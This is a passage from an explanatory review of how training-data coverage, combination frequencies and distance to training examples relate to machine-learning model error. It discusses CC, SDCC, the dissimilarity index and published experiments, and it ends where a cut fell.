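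As with the huskies and wolves, counting the label as a factor can reveal gaps that the inputs alone do not. Suppose the four animals are training data for a model that recognizes mammals. With "mammal" as a fourth factor, the table contains 18 of 24 possible pairs, so CC falls from 0.83 to 0.75. One of the new gaps is an ocean animal that isn't a mammal. A model trained on this table could learn that everything in the ocean is a mammal, and would then misclassify the sea turtle.

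Including the label as a factor in SDCC requires labels for both data sets. Someone who wants to know whether a model will work in a new region usually has only unlabelled images from there, so they have to leave the label out. Cody and colleagues included the label, but Cody and Freeman did not, so SDCC values from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Impossible combinations

CC also depends on which combinations the tester considers possible. No animal has hair without being a mammal, so that pair should not count as a gap, and excluding it raises CC from 18/24 to 18/23. But a tester who had never heard of echidnas, which have hair and lay eggs, might also exclude hair without live birth, and so hide a real gap.

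Kuhn and colleagues describe two ways to decide whether a missing combination counts as a gap. If the data are very extensive, a tester can assume that they contain every relevant combination. Otherwise, some missing combinations may still turn up in use. For example, a short simulation of a self-driving vehicle might include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads under sunny skies, but no snow under sunny skies. That combination counts as a gap only under the second approach.

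SDCC avoids this decision because it counts only interactions that occur in at least one of the data sets. This matters because much of the criticism of coverage measures for neural networks concerned the huge number of possible inputs that are unnatural. But SDCC cannot detect a gap that both sets share. If neither the training set nor the test set contains a rainy night, SDCC can be 0 in both directions, and only CC will show that something is missing.

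### Bins

Binning treats all the values inside a bin as the same and values on either side of its edge as different. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, give the example of a cut-off that classes a 35-year-old as young and a 36-year-old as old. If everyone in the training data is 35 or younger, a 36-year-old counts as uncovered, but adding some 36-year-olds makes 80-year-olds count as covered too.

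Wide bins hide gaps in coverage. Narrower bins reveal more of them but create more combinations to fill. Going from three bins per factor to six multiplies the number of possible pairs by 4 and the number of possible 3-way interactions by 8, while the number of images stays the same, so many more combinations are left empty.

Testers can place bin edges in several ways. Cody and colleagues used quartiles for average pixel value, which put a quarter of the images in each bin. Cody and Freeman divided each factor into five bins using k-means clustering, which places the edges between groups of similar values. With either method, a value outside the range of the training data falls into the bin at that end. A test image much darker than anything in training would count as "dark", and the tester would miss the gap. Adding a bin for values outside the training range solves this.

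### The strength t

Coverage falls as t rises. The four animals contain every individual value, so CC is 1 for t = 1, but it is 0.83 for t = 2. For t = 3, the animals cover only four of the eight possible combinations, so CC is 0.50. Kuhn and colleagues report the same pattern in tests that engineers wrote for the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation, which covered on average 78.6% of 2-way interactions, 57% of 3-way, 40.2% of 4-way, 20.2% of 5-way and 13% of 6-way.

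Part of this fall occurs because, for any choice of t factors, n samples can contain at most n different combinations. With 10,000 images and four values per factor, CC cannot exceed 61% for t = 7 or 15% for t = 8, whichever images the data set contains. SDCC has a similar problem because even two random halves of one data set will differ in many of their 7-way interactions. The SDCC between random halves of the training data gives a baseline for judging the SDCC of a new data set.

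A gap at one strength also creates gaps at every higher strength. If the training data have no rainy nights, they also have no rainy nights in a forest or in summer. With ten factors of four values each, one missing pair produces 32 missing 3-way interactions. Kuhn and colleagues therefore offer a filtered count, which includes a combination only if none of its smaller parts accounts for the difference. Here it would include the missing pair but not the 32 interactions that contain it.

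Cody and colleagues used t = 2 for the digits because most larger combinations included both the label and the region of the map. That is reasonable for four factors, but it can't show whether their network's errors depended on three factors at once.

### Substitutes for images and text

Pixels and words make poor factors, so testers need substitutes. Metadata, such as a text's language, topic and length, are the easiest to interpret. When nobody has recorded the relevant conditions, testers can derive factors from the data instead.

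Cody and colleagues derived a region factor for the digits with an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. They trained it on upright digits, compressing each image to 32 numbers. Then they used it to compress the digits at every angle, reduced the 32 numbers to the two dimensions along which the images varied most, and divided the resulting square into a five-by-five grid. Each of the 25 cells became a value of the region factor.

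Cody and Freeman used *metric learning*, which transforms data so that samples of the same class lie closer together and samples of different classes lie further apart. They tried three such methods on six public data sets, including data on wine, rice and breast cancer. The data were tabular and already had usable factors, so the researchers could compare coverage before and after the transformation. They turned each dimension of the transformed data into a factor with five bins. The new factors were better than the original ones at predicting errors on some data sets but not on others.

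The idea is sensible, since a gap should matter more along a dimension that separates the classes. But the three methods need class labels, and Cody and Freeman applied them to all the data, including the samples they later used for testing. A tester with unlabelled images from a new region would have to learn the transformation from the training data alone, and it might fit the new images less well.

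Derived factors are also hard to act on. A developer who learns that the training data has no rainy nights knows what to photograph. But if the missing pair is "bin 2 of dimension 3 with bin 5 of dimension 7", someone first has to look at the test images that contain it and work out what they have in common.

### Counting how often a combination appears

A single image is enough to close a gap in CC or SDCC. In the earlier vehicle detector example, rainy nights were the only pair missing from the training set. Adding one rainy night image to the 10,000 raises CC from 0.75 to 1, lowers SDCC(test \ training) from 0.25 to 0, and covers all 20 uncovered test images.

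The detector itself would hardly change. Training reduces the average error over all the images, and the new image contributes only about one ten-thousandth of that average, so the model can get it wrong with almost no effect on the average.

*Frequency coverage* records how often each interaction appears. For the detector, the counts are 8,000 images of dry days, 1,500 of rainy days, 500 of dry nights and none of rainy nights. A tester can reduce these counts to a single figure by treating an interaction as covered only if it appears a minimum number of times. With a minimum of 100 images, CC is 0.75, and with a minimum of 1,000 it is 0.50. There is no general rule for the right minimum, because some conditions are harder to learn than others. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measure *skew*, or how uneven the frequencies are, and found that standard methods for ranking a model's features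 by importance did not predict how skew would affect performance.

Frequencies also help to show whether a gap is accidental. Of the detector's 10,000 training images, 5% show night and 15% show rain. If the two were unrelated, about 75 images would show rainy nights. Finding none suggests a systematic cause, such as a camera crew that did not film on rainy nights. In a set of 400 images with the same proportions, the expected number would be three, and there would be about a 5% chance of finding none. Kuhn and colleagues warn that when there are more possible combinations than observations, some combinations will seem typical of one set purely by chance.

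*Combination frequency differencing* compares frequencies between two data sets. Kuhn and colleagues call a combination *distinguishing* for one set if it occurs there more than T times as often as in the other, where the analyst chooses T. If the sets differ in size, it makes sense to compare shares instead of counts:

| Interaction | Share of training images | Share of test images | Test share ÷ training share |
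|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 80% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Day, rain | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Night, dry | 5% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Night, rain | 0% | 2% | – |

With T = 2, rainy nights and dry nights are both distinguishing for the test set. Dry nights are 2.6 times as common in the test set as in the training set, but SDCC would report only the rainy nights, because the training set contains some dry ones.

The method was not designed for this comparison. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in a later draft, used it to compare members of a class with non-members. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) applied it to physical unclonable functions, circuits that chips use as a kind of fingerprint, to find combinations of bits with an unusually strong influence on the output. Badorf, Durso and colleagues come closer to the problem in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, where they look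 at distinguishing combinations in training and validation data.

### Coverage by neighbourhood

Another approach does without bins and combinations and measures distance directly. Asudeh and colleagues scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and count a point q as covered by a data set D if enough points of D lie near it:

|{p in D : distance(p, q) ≤ ρ}| ≥ k

The analyst chooses the radius ρ and the number k. A 36-year-old is now covered by the 35-year-olds, but an 80-year-old is not. Because k can be larger than one, the definition also includes a minimum frequency.

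For data with two attributes, Asudeh and colleagues map the uncovered region exactly. They divide the map into cells within which every point has the same k nearest training points. To check a new point, a program finds its cell and measures the distance to those k training points instead of to all of them. Dividing the space into cells becomes impractical with many attributes, so they then estimate the uncovered region from randomly chosen points.

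A fixed radius also stops working in many dimensions. Suppose 10,000 training points are spread evenly and the radius ρ is 0.1. With two attributes, a typical point has about 314 neighbours within that radius. With ten attributes, the expected number is about 0.000003, so almost every new point is uncovered. Real images are not spread evenly and vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which is why testers usually compress them first.

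The DataEval software library measures coverage for image data sets. DataEval's *Coverage* describes the method, which typically compresses the images with an autoencoder and then finds the smallest ball around each image that contains a set number of others, such as 30. An image with a large ball has few similar images in the data set. The tester can flag every image whose ball exceeds a chosen radius, or flag a fixed percentage of images with the largest balls. By default, DataEval flags 1% of the images in any data set as uncovered, so that percentage can't show whether one data set has better coverage than another. To compare test data with training data, a tester would need to measure the ball around each test image using only training images, and keep the cutoff radius fixed.

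The main advantage over counting interactions is that nobody has to list the relevant conditions in advance. In DataEval's example, a data set has plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. If the metadata don't include the background, counting interactions won't reveal this, but the beach images may lie far from the others in the compressed space. The method doesn't show why an image is isolated, so a person has to look at the image. The results also depend on what the compression keeps. An autoencoder trained only on daytime images may represent darkness badly, and could then place a night image close to images that look quite different.

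Neither kind of coverage accounts for which classes the model has to distinguish. Asudeh and colleagues point out that a gap far from the boundary between two classes may be harmless. A vehicle detector with no training images of open sea at night might still correctly report no vehicles in such images, because nothing in them looks like a vehicle.

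## Does accuracy fall on combinations missing from training data?

Models make more errors on samples that contain a combination missing from their training data. But in the published experiments, these samples account for only a small part of the accuracy lost when conditions change, and some missing combinations have no measurable effect. Most of the direct evidence comes from small studies by researchers at Virginia Tech and their collaborators, who also developed the measures.

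### Comparing whole data sets

In the California study, accuracy fell only for the model that moved from South to North. Coverage was also lower in that direction, at 88% compared with 98% in the other. Lanus and colleagues presented this in 2021 to illustrate how coverage might predict performance. But with only two directions to compare, any measure that differs between them has an even chance of matching the accuracy result.

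The percentages are also based on very few combinations. In their 2020 slides, Cody and colleagues described each image by 12 numbers, which were the average and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each number's range into three bins and counted only pairs that combine a bin of one number with the label, "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The Northern images contained 67 of them and the Southern images 60. Eight of the North's pairs were missing from the South, and one of the South's was missing from the North.

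Four of the eight combinations are aircraft in images with low average red, green, blue or brightness, all of which describe a dark image. The other four are aircraft in images where red, blue, hue or brightness varies a lot. The difference between 88% and 98% may therefore come from as few as two distinct gaps in the training data.

All eight missing pairs included the label "plane". Images without aircraft covered all 36 of their possible pairs in both regions. Every bin of every property therefore occurred in both regions, so someone with unlabelled Northern images could not have found the gaps.

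The gaps also affected too few images to explain the loss directly. For a retraining experiment, the researchers selected the Northern images with a 5-way interaction that included the label and was missing from the Southern images, which came to 146 of about 10,000. An image with a missing pair also contains missing 5-way interactions, so at most 146 images contained any of the eight missing pairs. Even if the model misclassified all 146, they would make up only about a fifth of its roughly 700 errors.

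After further training on some of the Northern images, a model classified 98% of the held-out ones correctly, so hard images alone don't explain the other errors. Moving north lowered accuracy, but mostly on images whose pairs all appeared in the training data.

### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 1,000 other upright digits and on 10,000 digits at each of six angles.

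| Angle | Accuracy | SDCC(training \ test) | SDCC(test \ training) | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 0.25 | 0.07 | – | 24% | 9% |
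| 90° | 17% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

(The table omits the number of uncovered images at 75 degrees because the published counts for that angle add up to more than 10,000.)

Only SDCC(training \ test) rises steadily as accuracy falls. Its correlation with accuracy is −0.88 over the six rotated sets. The correlation for SDCC(test \ training) is −0.44, which could easily be chance with six points.

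This fits poorly with the idea that combinations missing from the training data cause the errors, because if they did, SDCC(test \ training) should rise. SDCC(training \ test) measures only how narrow the test set is, and a narrow test set isn't necessarily hard. For example, a test set of only upright 1s would lack most of the training set's combinations, but the network would still classify nearly all of the images correctly.

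The six test sets also contain the same digits rotated by increasing angles, so they are not independent tests. Any quantity that grows with rotation, including the angle itself, would correlate with accuracy in the same way.

The result also depends on the choice of factors. In initial experiments that didn't use the region of the autoencoder's map as a factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. They included the region so that at least one factor would depend on rotation. Testers can choose a suitable factor in the same way if they know which shift to expect, but otherwise they may well choose factors that miss it.

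### Covered and uncovered images

Comparing single images gives better evidence that coverage is related to error. At every angle, the network did worse on uncovered images than on covered ones. At 15 degrees, it got 96% of the covered images right and 81% of the uncovered ones. Only 161 images were uncovered at that angle, but the Wilson interval for their accuracy runs from 74% to 86%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

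The number of uncovered images also grows with the angle, although SDCC(test \ training) barely changes. The share of uncovered samples therefore seems a better predictor of error than the share of missing combinations.

Even so, uncovered images explain little of the total loss, most of which occurred on covered images. At 60 degrees, the network got 31% of 7,874 covered images right and 10% of 2,126 uncovered ones, which gives 27% overall. If it had done as well on the uncovered images as on the covered ones, its overall accuracy would have been 31%, recovering only 4 of the 72 points it lost between 0 and 60 degrees. At 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees, the same improvement would recover at most about a tenth of the loss.

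Better factors would change this calculation. If rotation angle had been a factor, every rotated image would have been uncovered, and the whole loss in accuracy would have fallen on uncovered images. But coverage would not have distinguished a 15-degree rotation, which lowered accuracy by 4 points, from a 60-degree rotation, which lowered it by 72.

It is also unclear why the uncovered images were harder. More than half of the possible pairs in this study, 250 of 458, combine a digit's label with a region of the map. Suppose a rotated 7 lands in a region that contains many upright 1s but no upright 7s. It counts as uncovered, but the autoencoder also represents it as similar to a 1, so a classification error would be unsurprising. Coverage may help explain such an error, but nobody can tell that the image is uncovered without knowing that it is a 7. Cody and colleagues did not report how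 large the gap would be without the label.

Another comparison in the study shows that the region alone is a poor guide. The researchers relaxed the definition and counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there was. At 60 degrees, this shrank the gap to 31% for covered images and 26% for uncovered ones. At 90 degrees, the gap reversed, with 14% for covered images and 18% for uncovered ones. Cody and colleagues conclude that the pairings add information that the region lacks. That seems right, but much of it may come from the label.

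The mix of digits could also matter. A 0 is easier to recognize on its side than a 7. If the uncovered group contained few 0s, that alone would lower its accuracy. A breakdown by digit would show whether the gap remains within each digit.

### Six tabular data sets

Cody and Freeman looked for the same relation in six public non-image data sets, on wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. They split each data set at random ten times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a shallow decision tree, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each split. Then they separated the test samples that each classifier got right from those it got wrong, and measured how many of the training set's interactions each group lacked.

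They found a gap between the two groups in every case except the decision tree on the yeast data, where the gap was near zero. They take this as evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors on data other than handwritten digits.

But group size alone can produce such a gap. Misclassified samples are usually the smaller group, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations regardless of which samples are in it. The balance scale data show how large this effect can be. They have four features with five values each, and the 625 samples cover every possible combination once. Each pair of values occurs in 25 samples, so a random 80% of the data will almost certainly contain every pair, leaving no new pairs in the test samples.

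The support vector machine was 90% accurate on these data, so it misclassified about 12 of the 125 test samples in each split. Each sample contains six pairs, so 12 samples contain at most 72 of the 150 possible pairs. The misclassified group therefore lacked at least 52% of the training set's pairs, whatever caused the errors. If the errors were random, the 113 or so correctly classified samples would lack only about 1%. The two groups would therefore differ by about 50 percentage points or more, even though no test sample contained an unfamiliar pair.

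Two other results in the study fit this explanation. The only case without a gap was the decision tree on the yeast data, which was 48% accurate and so had correct and incorrect groups of almost the same size. The gap also widened as accuracy rose, which would happen even if the errors were random, because a more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer samples. Cody and Freeman instead interpret the wider gap to mean that coverage predicts errors better for more accurate classifiers.

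Cody and Freeman do not describe a control for group size. A simple one would be to draw random groups of correctly classified samples, each as large as the misclassified group, and measure how many interactions they lack. If the misclassified samples lacked more interactions than these groups did, that would be evidence that coverage is related to error. Until someone makes that comparison, the six data sets are only weak evidence of such a relationship.

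The study's main purpose was to test whether metric learning, the transformation described earlier, widens the gap. The table compares the best of the three metric-learning methods with the original features.

| Data set | Samples | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Balance scale | 625 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Same | Wider | Wider |
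| Yeast | 1,484 | Same | Wider | Same |
| Cars | 1,728 | Wider | Same | Same |
| Rice | 3,810 | Narrower | Narrower | Narrower |

The gap was wider in 10 of 18 cases, narrower in three and not significantly different in five. The rice data, the largest of the six datasets, gave the opposite of the hoped-for result at every strength.

Picking the best of three methods in each case makes a favourable result more likely. The 30 comparisons behind each entry reuse the same samples in different splits, so they are not independent and the p-values are probably too small. Comparing features for the same misclassified samples also does not remove the effect of group size. If a transformation spreads the data over more rare combinations, a small group will miss more of them, and the gap will widen even if the combinations are unrelated to the errors.

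### Removing combinations on purpose

None of these comparisons separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. To do that, a tester has to change the training data and keep the test data the same.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 with RarePlanes, the data set of satellite images with labelled aircraft mentioned earlier. They call the method *systematic inclusion and exclusion*. Lanus and Freeman describe its steps:

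1. Build one test set that contains every interaction of the chosen factors.
2. Choose an interaction and build a training set without it.
3. Train a model from scratch on that set, keeping the number of images, the architecture and the training settings constant.
4. Score the model separately on the test samples that contain the excluded interaction and on those that don't.
5. Repeat for every other interaction, and look for those where the two scores differ significantly.

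As a simplified example of why retraining helps, suppose one model trains without any desert images and another trains on the same number of images, including some of deserts.

| | Desert test images | Other test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without deserts | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Trained with deserts | 85% | 89% | 4 points |

The model trained without deserts does 20 points worse on them, and the missing training images account for 16 of those points. Deserts are somewhat harder in any case, since a model that has seen them still does 4 points worse on them.

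A study comes closer to a causal test when the researchers decide which combinations are missing from the training data. In the California data, the Southern images lacked dark aircraft, but they could also have differed from the Northern ones in many ways that nobody recorded. When researchers remove a combination themselves and score every model on the same test images, no model gets a harder test than another.

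The slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman seem to follow this logic. Their regression predicts performance from whether a group of test samples has the excluded values and whether the training set covered them, and the contrasts they report appear to combine the two. Such a combined contrast corresponds to the 16 points in the example, not the 20. In their control model, inclusion in training had no detectable effect (p = 0.42 for precision and 0.90 for recall).

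Only the effects of landscape and hour of day remained significant after the correction for 15 tests described earlier. The p-values for landscape were 0.0002 for precision and 0.0007 for recall, and those for hour of day were 0.0029 and 0.0011. For the satellite's maximum angle from the vertical, they were 0.64 and 0.24.

Some gaps in training data lower performance, but others may be harmless. If the training data lacked steep satellite angles, a coverage figure that included angle would fall, but on this evidence a buyer would have little reason to worry.

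The p-values don't show how much performance fell, and a tiny effect can be highly significant in a large test set. They may also overstate the certainty, because the regression weights each score by the number of test samples, but aircraft in the same satellite image are not independent, and neither are audio snippets from the same speaker. Training the same model twice can also give different scores, so a convincing result needs several training runs for each exclusion.

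Excluding a landscape also removes everything that occurs mainly in that landscape. If most of the desert images come from two airfields, training without deserts also leaves out those airfields, their runways and the types of aircraft parked there. The experiment shows that removing these images affects accuracy, but the cause may be the missing airfields or aircraft rather than the missing sand.

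The method also requires many training runs. Five factors with four values each have 160 pairs of values, so a full study needs at least 160 runs. It also needs test images of every combination, so it cannot measure the effect of a gap when nobody has images of the missing combination. These are often the gaps testers most want to know about.

### Rare combinations

A combination can be present in the training data but rare. The 2025 pilot study of frequency coverage by Lanus and colleagues suggests that rarity does not have a simple effect either. Uneven frequencies sometimes helped, and rankings of feature importance did not predict when they would. When uneven frequencies did harm, adding data did not always undo it.

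All three findings are plausible, but a pilot study on one data set cannot show that they hold generally. Uneven data can help if some conditions are easier to learn than others. Suppose a detector reaches its best daytime accuracy with only 1,000 day images, while its nighttime accuracy keeps improving up to 9,000 night images. If the training set is limited to 10,000 images, 1,000 day images and 9,000 night images will give better results than 5,000 of each.

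Feature importance measures how much a model relies on a feature, not how many examples it needs to learn the feature's effect. For example, a detector may rely heavily on whether an image shows night but need only a few hundred night images to learn the effect. Making night images rarer might then reduce its accuracy very little.

Extra data may not help because it often has the same proportions as the old data. If 0.1% of 10,000 images show rainy nights, that is 10 images. Collecting 100,000 images in the same way gives 100, but they still contribute only about 0.1% of the average error that training reduces. If the model's capacity is limited, training may still reduce accuracy on rainy nights in return for a small gain on dry days.

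These results make it hard to set a minimum number of training images per combination. A rule such as "at least 100 images of every pair" would be too strict for some pairs and too lenient for others, and the only way to find out which is to retrain with different numbers of images.

### The dispute over coverage inside networks

Before most of these experiments, critics had questioned whether coverage is useful for neural networks. They meant *structural coverage*, which measures how much of a network's internals a set of test inputs exercises. In one version, a tester divides each neuron's output range into sections and calculates the share of sections that at least one test input reaches. As in software testing, high coverage is supposed to indicate a thorough test.

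In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) objected that the analogy with software fails. *Adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, occur throughout the finely divided space of internal states, where the available natural inputs are very sparse. Earlier studies had credited high coverage with finding many errors, but Li and colleagues argued that the errors were probably found because those studies used searches aimed at adversarial inputs. In a passage quoted by Cody and colleagues, Li and colleagues added that their initial experiments with natural inputs showed no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and its number of misclassified inputs.

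Cody and colleagues reply that SDCC does not count unnatural combinations that occur in neither data set. They also say that their digit results "clearly falsify" the finding of no correlation, and Cody and Freeman repeat this claim.

The reply about unnatural combinations is a convincing defence of SDCC, but not of structural coverage. Cody and colleagues concede that the objection may be right about DeepGauge and DeepCT, which measure coverage inside networks.

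The claim to have falsified the other finding is much weaker, because the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues tested whether test sets that exercise more of a network's internal states contain more errors, whereas Cody and colleagues tested whether a network makes more errors on test sets that differ more from its training data. The second relationship could easily hold without the first. In the digit results, the test sets with the most errors covered the least of the training set's content, which is even the opposite of what is usually expected of test coverage.

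Cody and colleagues argue that looking at the data directly is equivalent to looking at a network's input layer, so their results also apply to coverage inside networks. But their classifier's input layer received 784 pixel values, while their coverage measure used four factors. One factor was the correct label, which the classifier never receives as input, and another was a region on a map made by a separate network.

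Coverage inside networks may still be useful. Yan and colleagues (2020) compared existing coverage measures for neural networks and found that structural and non-structural ones complement each other. But input coverage cannot answer the question that Li and colleagues raised. Answering it would require counting the errors on test sets of natural images that are equal in size and similar in difficulty but differ in structural coverage.

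## Does error grow with distance from the nearest training examples?

On average, error usually grows with distance from the training data. How closely it follows distance depends on which features are used to measure distance, how many training examples lie nearby and how noisy the labels are. Error can also be unrelated to distance. In one experiment with radar images, up to 92% of a test set counted as outlying, yet the models classified more than 90% of it correctly.

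Coverage only sorts samples into covered and uncovered, but distance also measures how unfamiliar each one is.

### Measuring error by distance

The tester first describes every sample by a list of numbers, such as an image's brightness and blur, or the values a neural network computes for it internally. Each list is a point in a *feature space*. Suppose there are two features and three training images, at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). A test image at (3, 1) lies 3.2, 1.0 and 4.2 away from them, so its distance to the nearest training image is 1.0.

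The tester repeats this for every test image, sorts the images into bins by distance and computes the error rate in each bin. For 1,000 test images, the result might look like this:

| Distance to nearest training image | Test images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Over 1.5 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |

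The Wilson interval for the error rate in the farthest bin runs from 28% to 54%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But that bin contains only a third of the errors, so rejecting all 50 of its images would still leave 42.

The table can also be used to forecast error in a new place with no labelled images. If 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the new images fall into the four bins, the expected error rate is 14.7%. This assumes that there is no conditional shift and that images at the same distance are equally hard in both places.

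The nearest training image may be mislabelled or odd, so many testers use the distance to the tenth-nearest image, or the average distance to the ten nearest.

### The dissimilarity index

Raw distances depend on the units of each variable. A difference of 100 millimetres of rain would outweigh a difference of 10 °C, although the temperature may matter more. Environmental scientists have worked out a remedy in some detail, because they often train a model on a few hundred field samples and then use it to map a continent.

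Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a *dissimilarity index* (DI) for this purpose. They cite Sheridan and colleagues (2004) as an earlier example of measuring distance to the training data. The distance between two places a and b is

d(a, b) = √( Σ (w<sub>j</sub> × (a<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>) / σ<sub>j</sub>)² )

where σ<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of predictor j in the training data and w<sub>j</sub> is its importance to the trained model. They measure importance by shuffling one predictor's values and recording how much the model's squared error rises. The DI of a new place is its distance to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

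Suppose a model uses temperature, with an importance of 3, and rainfall, with an importance of 1. A new place differs from its nearest training point by one standard deviation in each, so the distance is √(3² + 1²), or 3.2. If the average distance between training points is 4, dividing by it gives a DI of 0.79. The DI would be 0.25 if the place differed only in rainfall and 0.75 if it differed only in temperature. A DI of 0 means the place has the same predictor values as some training point. A DI above 1 means the place is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

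Meyer and Pebesma tested the dissimilarity index (DI) on an invented variable computed from climate data for all of Europe, so they knew its true value everywhere. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 50 random places. The correlation between the DI and the size of the model's error was 0.71, and fell to 0.62 when they left out the importance weights.

Researchers often use the disagreement between a forest's trees as a measure of uncertainty, but here its pattern across the map did not match that of the errors. Each tree predicts an average of training values, and every place hotter than the hottest training point falls into the same outermost branches. Beyond that point, the trees' predictions stop changing, so their disagreement does not increase however far a place is from the training data.

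### The area of applicability

A map-maker needs to know how large a DI is too large. Meyer and Pebesma define the *area of applicability* as the area where the model's error is, on average, the same as its error in cross-validation. In cross-validation, a researcher divides the training data into parts, called *folds*, and holds out each in turn.

The threshold comes from the same folds. Each training point gets a DI based on its distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. These DIs show how far the test points were from the training data during cross-validation. If none was above 0.6, the cross-validation error is no guide to the error at places with a DI of 1.5.

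The 2020 preprint sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these training DIs. The 2021 published version uses a standard outlier rule instead. According to *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for assessing such models, the threshold is the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30, the threshold is 0.60.

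Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% threshold after running 972 simulations with 25 to 100 training points each. With that threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, for a variable that ran from 0 to 1 in their worked example. This agreement is partly built in, since they picked the threshold that produced it and did not check it on simulations of another design. They recommend it "with reservations" for that reason. The contrast with the area outside is more informative. In the example with 50 places, the cross-validation error was 0.08, the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. (These are root mean square errors, or RMSE, which give large errors extra weight.)

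A prediction with a high DI can still be right. If the variable levels off beyond the last training point, a random forest that predicts a constant there will be right by luck. The area of applicability therefore marks where the tester has evidence about the error.

### Why random splits make test points too easy

A random split usually puts test points very close to training points. Suppose researchers take ten soil samples at each of 50 sites and split them at random into ten folds. A test sample would have no neighbour from its own site in the training data only if the other nine samples from that site landed in the same fold, which has a chance of about one in a billion. But when the model is used at a new site, the training data contain no samples from that site.

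Meyer and Pebesma simulated this case with 500 training points in 50 clusters. The cross-validation error was 0.021 with random folds and 0.039 when they held out whole clusters. Each figure was roughly right for its own area of applicability. With random folds, the threshold was low and the area was small, and the true error inside it was 0.024. With whole clusters held out, the area was much larger and the true error inside it was 0.043. The random-fold error was misleading only if applied to the whole map.

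The difference can be large on real data. In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) predicted the number of plant species across South America from clustered vegetation surveys. The model explained 71% of the variation in species numbers when tested with random folds, but only 47% when the distances between training and test folds matched those between the surveys and the places where the model would be used.

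The choice of split also affected which model looked best. A model with five predictors instead of eleven had a slightly higher RMSE than the full model on random folds (24.3 species against 24.2), but a lower one on the matched folds (32.0 against 33.3). Some predictors probably helped the full model fit the surveyed places without capturing relationships that held elsewhere.

Holding out whole regions can also be too strict. If the training points are already spread evenly over the map, any new place has a training point nearby, and removing a whole region creates gaps that the model will never face. Meyer and colleagues therefore choose the folds by matching distances:

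1. Measure the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training point.
2. Group the training points into clusters, and merge the clusters into folds.
3. Measure the distance from each training point to the nearest one in another fold.
4. Repeat with different numbers of clusters, and keep the folds whose distances come closest to those in step 1.

The method compares the two sets of distances by plotting, for each set, the share of points within any given distance and measuring the area between the two curves. When the data are evenly spread, it selects random folds.

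These distances are in kilometres, so the folds can match them and still leave some environments untested. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) simulated a variable across Europe and trained a model on 100 random places. Cross-validation with matched folds estimated an RMSE of 0.05, but the true RMSE was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of it. Almost all of the extra error therefore came from the remaining 10%, where the RMSE must have been about 0.3. Those places were near enough to training points on the map but had climates unlike the ones in the training data.

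### One neighbour or many

The DI depends on a single training point, so it can be the same for a place with one similar training point and a place with fifty. Schumacher and colleagues count the training points within the threshold distance and call this number the *local training point density*. A place outside the area of applicability has a density of zero.

Across groups of places with similar DI values, the DI explained 57% of the variation in true RMSE when training points were placed randomly and 40% when they were clustered. Across groups with similar density, density explained 74% and 71%. Errors at single places vary much more than these group averages, so neither measure would predict them nearly as well. Inside the area of applicability, places with few similar training points had errors above the cross-validation average, and places with many had errors well below it.

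In the South American data, much of the western Amazon had a low DI because each location there resembled at least one training point, but the density measure showed that few training points were similar. Schumacher and colleagues expect larger errors there, although nobody has the survey data to check.

Materials scientists often combine distance and density in one number with *kernel density estimation*. Every training point adds to a new point's score, and closer points add more. With a common formula, a training point at distance 1 adds 0.61 and one at distance 3 adds 0.01, so eight points at distance 1 add far more than a single point at that distance. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that such a score separated materials inside a model's domain from those outside it, across several types of model and several material properties. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach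 for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies a version that uses only the nearest neighbours to models of atoms. This version needs one trained model, whereas the usual method trains several and measures how much their predictions differ.

### Soil fungi

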